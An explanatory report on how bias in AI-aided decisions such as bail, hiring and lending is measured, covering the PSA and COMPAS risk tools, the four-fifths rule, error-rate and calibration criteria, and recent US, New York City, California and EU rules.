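# Bias in AI-aided decisions: how it is measured and what the measurements can show

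## How an AI-aided decision works and what can be biased in it

An AI-aided decision is one that a human makes about a person after seeing a score or recommendation from a computer system. Judges make such decisions when setting bail, banks when granting loans, recruiters when choosing whom to contact, and welfare offices when checking eligibility for support. In this report, the tool is the system that gives the score or recommendation, and the decision-maker is the person who makes the final decision. Many tools are simpler than the name AI suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, that most risk tools now in use appear to rest on old statistical formulas and that machine learning is rare.

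In the 1960s, psychometricians were already concerned that predictions based on educational tests might be unfair to some groups (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*). The concern reached a wide public in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had marked black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk mark was correct about equally often for both groups. Both statements were true, and much of the later research tries to address the conflict between these two measures of fairness.

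### One decision from start to finish

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a convenient example because its formula is public. Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropy, created it in 2013 to help judges decide, shortly after an arrest, on what terms a person may go home before trial. Dozens of jurisdictions have adopted it, according to the *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, a handbook from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research for courts considering it.

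Court staff begin by looking up nine facts: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, and six facts about earlier convictions, missed court dates and sentences to incarceration. Race and sex are not on the list, but bias can still enter because a conviction appears in the record only if the police made an arrest, and the police do not arrest everyone who does the same thing. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar problem in lending, where a bank's files have no record of loans that immigrants took and repaid informally within their own community.

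Software then turns the facts into points. The tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) are short enough to work through by hand. For example, a 21-year-old with a pending charge, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and nothing else on file gets 6 points for the risk of a new arrest: 2 for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction. Six points convert to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. At 23, the same person with the same record would have 4 points and a score of 3.

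The choice of facts and weights was based on 1.5 million past cases, only about half of which were usable. In the rest, people had stayed in jail or data were missing, so the formula reflects the people earlier judges chose to release. A single formula can also fit one group worse than another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that treating women's records like men's can overstate women's risk of reoffending.

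The source of a skewed score is easy to misjudge. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague building a tool to rate job candidates notices that women get low ratings, so he adds more women's files, but the ratings don't improve. His tool learns from ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and the added files reflect the same preferences.

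A tool turns a score into advice by flagging people whose score reaches a threshold. The PSA raises a "violence flag" at 4 points on a separate count. A 20-year-old with a violent current charge and a pending charge has 4 points, while a 21-year-old in the same position has 3 and gets no flag. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard the choice of threshold as a matter of values, since a lower one flags more of the people who would offend and also more of those who would not. The advice can also depend on local policy. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a further formula combined the scores with the county's resources and its tolerance for risk, and recommended either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release without a deposit. If one group's scores are generally higher than another's, a common threshold will flag a larger share of that group, even when every score is accurate.

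A person then makes the decision. In Dane County, a court employee gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history they were based on. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that the judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, and sometimes heard more about the arrest from the assistant district attorney. *Triage Score* (2026) studies four Utah counties, where judges made the same kind of decision from paper files, without a live hearing.

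Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), a function of the recorded facts alone, and the judge's as g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information missing from the record, such as signs of remorse, and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue. A judge may interpret U differently for different groups or be influenced by ε. Judges may also show automation bias, which ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), an international technical report, defines as the human tendency to favour automated suggestions and to ignore contrary information even when that information is correct.

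Court and police records later give an approximate record of whether the person came to court and avoided committing new crimes. In the Utah trial, "failure to appear" meant that the court had issued a warrant over a missed date. "New criminal activity" meant that the police had arrested or cited the person for an offence that can lead to incarceration, so someone who committed a crime and was never caught counted as a success.

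The decision can also change the outcome that the tool predicts. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender who charges more interest to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default. The higher payments make the predicted default more likely. If the lender then retrains the tool on the result, the effect carries over into later applicants' scores.

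### The tool, the decision-maker and the two together

A claim of bias may concern the tool alone, the decision-maker alone, or the decision-maker using the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organise their review around this division and argue that an answer about one does not determine the answer about another. For example, a tool may predict well but no better than the judges, or it may predict better than they do but have no effect on decisions because they disregard it.

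In the Dane County trial, the court gave the judge the printout in some cases and withheld it in others, essentially at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations. The judge departed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without the printout and in about 25% with it. If the recommendations had taken effect automatically, a little over a third of the arrested people would have faced cash bail. The judge imposed it on about a quarter, with or without the printout. An audit of the recommendations would therefore have examined a different decision from the one the judge made in about a quarter of the cases with the printout.

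Decision-makers can depart from a tool's advice in ways that differ by group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a study of sentencing in Virginia in which race predicted when judges deviated from the tool's advice, and the deviations were associated with longer sentences for black people. Testing the tool's advice alone would not have revealed this pattern.

The result of combining a human and an algorithm does not always fall between the results each would produce alone. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where a tool offers recruiters a list of candidates before they search the CV database themselves. The study divided women's selection rate by men's, so a value of 1 means equal rates.

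| Who selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Tool alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list, then searched | 0.854 |

The third figure is higher than both of the first two, though most people would have guessed that it lay between them. Part of the advantage may come from the jobs themselves, because the recruiters chose when to consult the list, often according to how hard the job looked. The tool's own recommendations were slightly more even for the jobs in which recruiters consulted the list (0.710). Even so, nobody could have worked out the third figure from the other two.

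In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) observe that most earlier work examined the biases of people and of AI systems separately, and that researchers studying the two together have mostly tried to improve performance rather than fairness.

### Three meanings of bias

The word "bias" also causes confusion because it has several meanings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" performance or outcomes. This definition covers at least three different complaints: systematic error, where estimates are off in a consistent direction; different treatment because of group membership; and differences in results that nothing justifies.

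Each can occur without the others. Suppose a lender has branches in three towns. It uses a tool to estimate every applicant's chance of repaying, and approves everyone whose estimate is above a threshold.

In Ashby, the tool was trained on data collected during a recession, and it underestimates everyone's chance of repaying by ten percentage points. Women and men have similar files and get loans at the same rate. The tool's error is systematic, but it does not depend on the applicant's sex.

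In Barton, women have thin credit files because banks used to open household accounts in the husband's name. Yet a woman with a thin file repays as reliably as a man with a thick one, so the lender adds points to women's scores. The corrected estimates are accurate, and approval rates are equal for men and women. But a woman now gets a higher score than a man with an identical file.

In Colby, the estimates are accurate and the tool has no information about sex, directly or through other facts. Employers have long paid women less for the same work, which leaves women less money to repay loans. The lender approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Many people would call that gap unjustified because it extends the harm of unfair pay to women seeking loans. Others hold that a lender is responsible only for its own conduct. More data on repayment would not reduce this disagreement.

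Mitchell and colleagues call what happens in Colby societal bias. They distinguish it from statistical bias, meaning a mismatch between the data and the world as it is. In their example, even a perfect measurement of crime would be unbiased only in the statistical sense, because crime rates also reflect social conditions and decisions about what to count as a crime.

Other writers define bias differently, so two studies that both report "bias" may be measuring different things. ISO/IEC counts any systematic difference in treatment as a bias, whether good or bad. Under this definition, a university that prefers qualified applicants is biased, even though it may be fair. Rejecting everybody would be unfair but not biased. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) reserves the word for a direct causal effect that people consider unjustified, so Barton's extra points would count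 as bias only if the correction were unjustified. Colby's gap would be a "disparity", an effect that includes a bias at some step in the causal path, in this case in the wages.

Computer scientists have loosely borrowed the legal terms "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact". *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) points out that machine-learning papers often equate disparate treatment with any use of a protected attribute such as race or sex. In US law, the key question is whether someone acted with discriminatory intent, and software has no intentions. Disparate impact concerns unequal results, and trying to avoid it can lead to disparate treatment. The US Supreme Court once found disparate treatment where a city had held back promotions because it feared their racial make-up would expose it to a disparate-impact claim.

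### Counting right and wrong predictions

Most measures of bias start from a simple count. In an invented example, a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people each to predict an outcome such as a missed court date or an unpaid loan. It flags everyone who scores above a threshold, which is the same for both groups. In group A it flags 500 people, and the predicted outcome occurs for 350 of them. In group B it flags 200, and the outcome occurs for 140.

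| | A: outcome occurs | A: does not occur | B: outcome occurs | B: does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 150 | 140 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 350 | 60 | 740 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 200 | 800 |

The base rate is the share of people in a group who have the outcome. It is 50% in A and 20% in B. A false positive is someone who is flagged but does not have the outcome, and a false negative is someone who is not flagged but does have it.

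The false positive rate is the share of people the tool flags among those who would have done nothing wrong. In A that is 150 out of 500, or 30%, and in B it is 60 out of 800, or 7.5%. The false negative rate is the share of people the tool misses among those in whom the outcome occurs. That is 150 out of 500 in A and 60 out of 200 in B, or 30% in both.

The 60 false positives in B are 7.5% of the people in whom the outcome does not occur, but 30% of the people whom the tool flags. The second figure is called the false discovery rate, and it is also 30% in A. A flag is therefore equally reliable in the two groups, but a person in whom the outcome does not occur is four times as likely to be flagged in A as in B. The COMPAS dispute was about the same kind of conflict between the reliability of a flag and the false positive rate.

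Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these rates because it depends partly on how common the outcome is in each group. The tool is correct for 70% of group A and 88% of group B, but this gap doesn't show that it predicts outcomes much better in B. The outcome is rare in B, so a tool that flagged nobody would be correct for about 80% of that group.

Lowering the threshold flags more people, so the false negative rate falls or stays the same and the false positive rate rises or stays the same. A tool that flags everyone has a false negative rate of 0% and a false positive rate of 100%. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

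A false positive does not prove that the score behind it was faulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains, a score that means a 70% risk is accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it go on to reoffend and three do not.

The same table can be used for a human's decisions, with the decision in place of the flag. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as a false positive when the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The recommendations alone tended to produce more false positives than the judge did, and showing them to the judge did not significantly change the judge's errors. Real tables are harder to fill in than invented ones because, once a judge has imposed cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done without it.

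## Comparing selection rates

The simplest test for bias needs two facts about each person: which group they belong to, and whether they got the favourable decision. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who got it. A tool or decision-maker meets the criterion of equal selection rates when this share is the same in every group. Researchers also call the criterion demographic parity or statistical parity. In symbols, with D = 1 for a favourable decision and G for the group:

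$$P(D=1 \mid G=A) = P(D=1 \mid G=B)$$

In the two-group example above, a flag counts against a person, so the selection rate is the share of people who are not flagged, which is 50% in group A and 80% in group B. The tool therefore fails the criterion. This result does not depend on whether the tool predicted anyone's behaviour correctly.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Two groups almost never have exactly the same selection rate, so a test needs some way to tell a large gap from a small one. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

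$$r_A = \frac{s_A}{s_B} = \frac{0.50}{0.80} = 0.625$$

In the United States, the best-known cut-off for this ratio is the "four-fifths rule" in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, adopted the guidelines with other agencies. Under the rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

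If groups A and B were job applicants, their ratio of 0.625 would fall well below the cut-off. To reach it, group A would need a selection rate of at least 64%, so the tool could flag at most 360 members of the group instead of 500. In the Danish recruiting study described earlier, the tool's top recommendations would also have missed the cut-off, while the recruiters' own choices would have met it, although the American rule has no force in Denmark.

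A gap can also arise by luck. Analysts usually check for this with a two-sample test, which measures how surprising the gap would be if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection. The first step is to pool the groups. In the example, 1,300 of 2,000 people went unflagged, so the pooled rate p̂ is 0.65. The test statistic z then divides the gap by the typical size of the gaps that chance would produce in groups of this size, n:

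$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}} = \frac{0.50-0.80}{0.0213} \approx -14$$

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, which would happen about one time in twenty if the underlying rates were equal. Here chance would typically produce a gap of about 2 percentage points, and the observed gap is 30.

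*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of the hiring vendor pymetrics, counts a job as showing adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is significant. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

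### Where the ratio and the test mislead

Suppose a welfare office uses a tool to pick claimants for fraud investigation, and it picks 2% of one group and 8% of another. The second group's rate is four times the first's, but the impact ratio calculated from the shares not investigated, 98% and 92%, is 0.94, which is above four-fifths. If the second group's investigation rate rose to 21%, more than ten times the first group's, the ratio would still be above four-fifths.

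The opposite happens when selection is rare. If an employer hires 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.5, but the rejection rates are nearly equal, at 98% and 99%. Comparing either rate is valid, but the choice between them can determine the conclusion.

For the same reason, moving the threshold can change the ratio without any change to the scores. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart (the standard deviation is a measure of the curve's width). Three thresholds give these results:

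| Threshold | Higher-scoring group selected | Lower-scoring group selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.7% | 93.3% | 0.95 |
| Middle | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| High | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.27 |

The significance test has a different problem because its result depends heavily on the number of people. With 10 people in each group instead of 1,000, selection rates of 50% and 80% still give a ratio of 0.625, but z shrinks to −1.4 and the gap could easily be due to chance. Two more favourable decisions in group A would raise the ratio to 0.875. A gap of this size becomes significant at about 20 people per group.

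In very large groups, almost any gap is statistically significant. With a million people in each group, selection rates of 50.0% and 50.2% give a z of −2.8, although the ratio is 0.996 and few people would think the difference large enough to justify a lawsuit. Requiring both a low ratio and a significant gap guards against flagging trivial differences or differences due to chance, but it can miss real discrimination in small firms, which may never have enough applicants for a significant result.

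Testing many jobs also creates false alarms. If an employer with no underlying gaps ran 200 tests at the 5% level, about ten would be significant by chance. Bommasani and colleagues tested hundreds of jobs, so they also reported results under a stricter standard that corrects for the number of tests.

### The case for equal selection rates and the case against

Auditors can compare selection rates without knowing how the decisions turned out, which is the main practical advantage of this measure. An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job, and a lender waits years to learn whether a borrower repays. Auditors can calculate selection rates as soon as the decisions are made, and in the same way whether a manager, a formula or a vendor's secret software made them. Flawed records of past performance cannot distort the rates.

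The comparison can also expose barriers that look neutral. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a power company in North Carolina that required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. According to the 1960 census, 12% of black men and 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, a ratio of 0.35. White employees without diplomas, hired before the requirement, were doing the same jobs satisfactorily. The Court ruled that the company could not use a requirement with such an effect unless it was related to the job. Checking only whether the company applied the diploma rule equally would not have revealed this effect.

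The main objection is that groups can differ in ways that matter to the decision. In the two-group example, the predicted outcome occurs for 500 people in A and 200 in B. A tool that never made a mistake would flag exactly those people, and its impact ratio would be 0.625, the same as the imperfect tool's. The ratio therefore cannot be used to tell an accurate tool from one that is wrong about 30% of the people it flags. To equalise the selection rates at 80%, the tool could flag only 200 people in A, so it would miss at least 300 of the 500 for whom the outcome occurs.

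Supporters can reply that the different base rates may result from past injustice, as with the unfair wages in Colby, the imaginary town in the previous section. That is sometimes true, and it is a reason to care about the gap. But changing the flags may not be a good remedy. If the flags predict unpaid loans, for example, lending more to people who cannot repay may leave them worse off.

Equal rates can also hide bad treatment. An employer could study men's files closely and interview the best 10%, then draw 10% of the women by lottery. The impact ratio would be 1, yet the employer would have passed over many of the strongest women. On average, the women interviewed would be weaker than the men interviewed, which might seem to confirm the employer's prejudice.

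### Comparing people with similar qualifications

One compromise is to compare selection rates among people who have the same relevant qualifications. The criterion becomes:

$$P(D=1 \mid G=A, L=\ell) = P(D=1 \mid G=B, L=\ell)$$

where L stands for the qualifications and the equality must hold for each value ℓ. In an invented example, a shipyard hires welders, some of whom hold a certificate.

| | A: applied | A: hired | B: applied | B: hired |
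|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 200 | 160 (80%) | 600 | 480 (80%) |
| No certificate | 800 | 240 (30%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |

The impact ratio is 0.67 over all applicants and 1 among people with the same certificate status. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on whether certified welders do better work. If they do, the shipyard has a good explanation for the gap. If they don't, comparing only people with the same certificate status hides the barrier the certificate creates. Investigators at Duke Power would have missed the effect of the diploma requirement if they had compared only people with diplomas.

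A comparison of selection rates that leaves out a relevant qualification can make a fair employer look biased. Adjusting for a qualification measure that is itself affected by bias can hide an employer's bias. It is hard to decide whether to include a manager's past ratings, because they may reflect both how well someone works and the manager's prejudice, and a statistical test on selection rates cannot separate the two.

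Comparing only applicants with similar qualifications also shrinks the samples. If 1,000 applicants from each group fall into 50 kinds of qualification, each comparison has about 20 people per group, which is barely enough to detect a gap as wide as that between selection rates of 50% and 80%. An analyst can fit a statistical model instead of splitting the data, but the model relies on assumptions about how qualifications combine, and someone still has to choose which qualifications to include.

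US employment law handles the problem partly by dividing the burden of proof. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as Congress amended it in 1991, a claimant must first show that a practice has a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A low impact ratio therefore starts the argument about qualifications but does not settle it.

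### Federal law since 2025

The federal government has been withdrawing from this approach. In January 2025, the EEOC (2025) took down its guidance on how to assess adverse impact from hiring algorithms. In April, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. Part of the dispute concerns the second step, where the employer defends the practice. According to Mondaq's summary of the opinion, the guidelines call for a formal study to show that a selection procedure is job-related, which the Office thinks is far more than the statute requires. The Office would instead presume that common selection procedures are lawful.

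The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulation in July. OPM's announcement gives the central objection to the measure, that liability for unequal results encourages employers to take race into account. This tension is real, because an employer can raise a low ratio by removing a pointless requirement but also by favouring applicants from the less selected group. The Supreme Court case mentioned earlier, about a city that held back promotions, involved a similar tension.

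The EEOC planned to follow. According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan reached the White House for review in October. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the deciding vote was 2–1 and took place on 8 December 2026. That report needs confirmation from the commission, and NPR's account of the commission's decisions that day does not mention the vote.

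Even if the EEOC removes its version of the guidelines, other agencies have their own. The Labor Department's copy was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-June 2026, and the EEOC has said that its action would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. More importantly, disparate-impact liability is in the statute. Because applicants can still sue, Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates. But the federal government's official cut-off for when a gap deserves attention would disappear.

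An EEOC vote on 8 December also affects measurement. The commission decided 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). These reports counted employees, not applicants, so nobody could calculate a selection rate from them alone, but investigators often looked at them first when deciding which employers to examine. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, argues that companies used the figures to justify choosing people by race or sex, and that investigators can still subpoena data. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said it would make discrimination "harder to prove".

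### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain an independent audit every year, including impact ratios, of any automated tool they use to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law was the first in the world to require employers to commission and publish bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026) lists fines of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 after that.

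If the tool selects or rejects people, the city's rules require the auditor to calculate each group's selection rate and divide it by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample in place of the selection rate. The auditor does this for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, such as Hispanic women. *Null Compliance* calls this a "disparate impact audit" because the calculation covers only one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups.

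Because the audit uses the median score as its threshold, the ratio it publishes can differ greatly from the ratio at the threshold an employer actually uses. For the two bell curves in the threshold table, if the groups were equally large, about 60% of one group and 40% of the other would score above the median, and the published ratio would be 0.67. If an employer interviewed only the very highest scorers, the ratio of its selection rates would be nearer 0.27.

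The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though the figure might help an applicant who sued under another law. The law is meant to put pressure on employers through publicity, which depends on employers publishing their ratios.

Few employers appear to publish audits of their tools. *Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The investigators could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because the law covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit may be ignoring the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, or may use no such tool.

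In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that enforcement of the law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was "ineffective", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same number of companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list further problems, including inconsistent handling of complaints and little effort to find violations that no one had complained about. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. These findings concern whether employers did the paperwork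 and don't show how many of the tools are biased.

### California and the Workday case

California gives employers a reason to test their tools for bias but does not prescribe a formula. State rules in force since October 2025 apply existing employment discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep relevant records for four years. If an applicant sues, whether the employer tested for bias, how good the tests were, and what it did about the results can all count for or against it. The rules do not require a yearly audit. Lawmakers were advancing bills with new testing duties in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

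The best-known lawsuit over such a tool is also in California, in federal court. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. Workday denies the allegations. In 2024 the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software. Under that theory, both a vendor and its customers would be answerable for a disparate impact.

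In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together because their claims were similar enough, but did not decide whether the software was biased. A New York City audit could not have shown whether it was biased against older applicants either, because the city's calculation leaves out age.

The case also shows that a significance test may contribute little at this scale. Workday told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejections during the period at issue. If each age group had 500 million applications, a gap of one hundredth of a percentage point in selection rates would be statistically significant. The parties would have to argue about whether a gap is large enough to matter, what explains it, and whether to calculate it across all of Workday's customers or for each employer separately.

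### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, approaches bias mainly through data. Article 10 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Providers of these systems must check their training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

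To compare groups, a provider has to know who belongs to each, but European data protection law tightly restricts the use of information such as ethnicity or health. The Act therefore lets providers process such data in exceptional cases, if they cannot detect and correct bias effectively by other means and they follow strict safeguards.

As adopted, the Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties in areas such as hiring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest. Article 10 has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. It doesn't specify a measure of bias, so a provider could compare the groups' selection rates or how often the system is wrong about each group.

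## Comparing errors and calibration, and why they conflict

An auditor who knows how the decisions turned out can check how often the tool was wrong about each group and how reliable its scores were, as well as comparing selection rates. There are several such checks, and when base rates differ between groups, a tool that passes one will usually fail another.

### Equal error rates, predictive parity and calibration

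Write F = 1 for a person the tool flags and Y = 1 for a person in whom the predicted outcome occurs, with G for the group as before. A tool has equal error rates if its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same in both groups:

$$P(F=1 \mid Y=0, G=A) = P(F=1 \mid Y=0, G=B)$$

$$P(F=0 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(F=0 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

Computer scientists call this criterion separation or equalized odds. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro introduced the second name in 2016. The criterion concerns a question that a loan applicant might ask: if I am going to repay, how likely is the tool to flag me anyway, and would that be less likely if I were in the other group?

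A loan officer has a different question. The officer sees the flag but cannot see the future, and wants to know how often people with a flag fail to repay. The share of flagged people in whom the outcome occurs is the positive predictive value, or PPV. A tool satisfies predictive parity if its PPV is the same in both groups:

$$P(Y=1 \mid F=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid F=1, G=B)$$

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, require equal PPV across groups and also require the outcome to occur equally often among unflagged people in each group. The two-group example from the first section meets only the first requirement. The PPV is 70% in both groups, but the outcome occurs for 30% of the unflagged people in group A and 7.5% of those in group B.

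Calibration within groups concerns the score, S, before anyone applies a threshold. In each group, the outcome should occur for a share s of the people with score s:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B) = s$$

Many tools give scores that are not probabilities, such as COMPAS, which scores people from 1 to 10. For these tools, researchers check only whether the outcome is equally common in both groups at each score. Calibration is a modest requirement. A tool that gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated if those were the groups' actual outcome rates, but it could not tell people in the same group apart.

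A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose a tool flags everyone who scores above 0.5, and everyone it flags scores either 0.6 or 0.9. If half of the flagged people in one group score 0.9, the outcome occurs for 75% of that group's flagged people. If only a fifth of the flagged people in the other group score 0.9, it occurs for 66%. Benger and Ligett found a large gap of this kind in US credit scores from FICO. Under the most accurate rule for predicting who would repay, 91% of the white people predicted to repay did so, compared with 79% of the black people.

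### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica published the data behind its 2016 criticism of COMPAS. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They kept the people the county had scored before trial and looked up who was arrested again within two years. Rearrest is only a stand-in for crime, but it was the outcome COMPAS was meant to predict. COMPAS's developer labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and ProPublica counted anyone with a medium or high score as flagged.

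These percentages come from ProPublica's counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested among flagged people (PPV) | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Rearrested among unflagged people | 35.0% | 28.8% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on error rates. Besides the gap in false positives described earlier, it reported that COMPAS had labeled as low risk a much larger share of rearrested white defendants than of rearrested Black defendants.

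Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied by citing the PPV, which was slightly higher for black defendants. Three other researchers, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, argued that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) checked all of these claims on ProPublica's data. COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and satisfied predictive parity at any threshold that critics had seriously proposed, but its error rates were unequal at every threshold. The two sides had calculated their rates from the same counts but divided them by different totals.

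A higher threshold than ProPublica's, which some critics thought too low, would not have helped Northpointe's case much. When ProPublica counted only the "high" label as a flag, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk. Differences in criminal record did not account for the whole gap either. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge.

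According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica mistakenly kept too many rearrested people in its two-year dataset. This made the overall rearrest rate 45.1% instead of 36.2%, so the base rates and PPVs in the table are probably too high. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the error rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

The dispute was about race, and calibration by race doesn't guarantee calibration by sex. In the same data, 61.2% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk were rearrested within two years, but only 47.5% of the women. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk.

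### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that a group's base rate, PPV and false negative rate together determine its false positive rate. The derivation only requires counting people.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The outcome occurs for pN of them, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of those, where FNR is the false negative rate. That gives pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people in whom the outcome does not occur gives the false positive rate, FPR:

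$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

In the two-group example, the PPV is 0.70 and the false negative rate is 0.30 in both groups. Only the base rates differ:

$$FPR_A = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 0.7 = 0.30 \qquad FPR_B = \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 0.7 = 0.075$$

No adjustment to the tool could keep the first two figures equal and also equalise the third.

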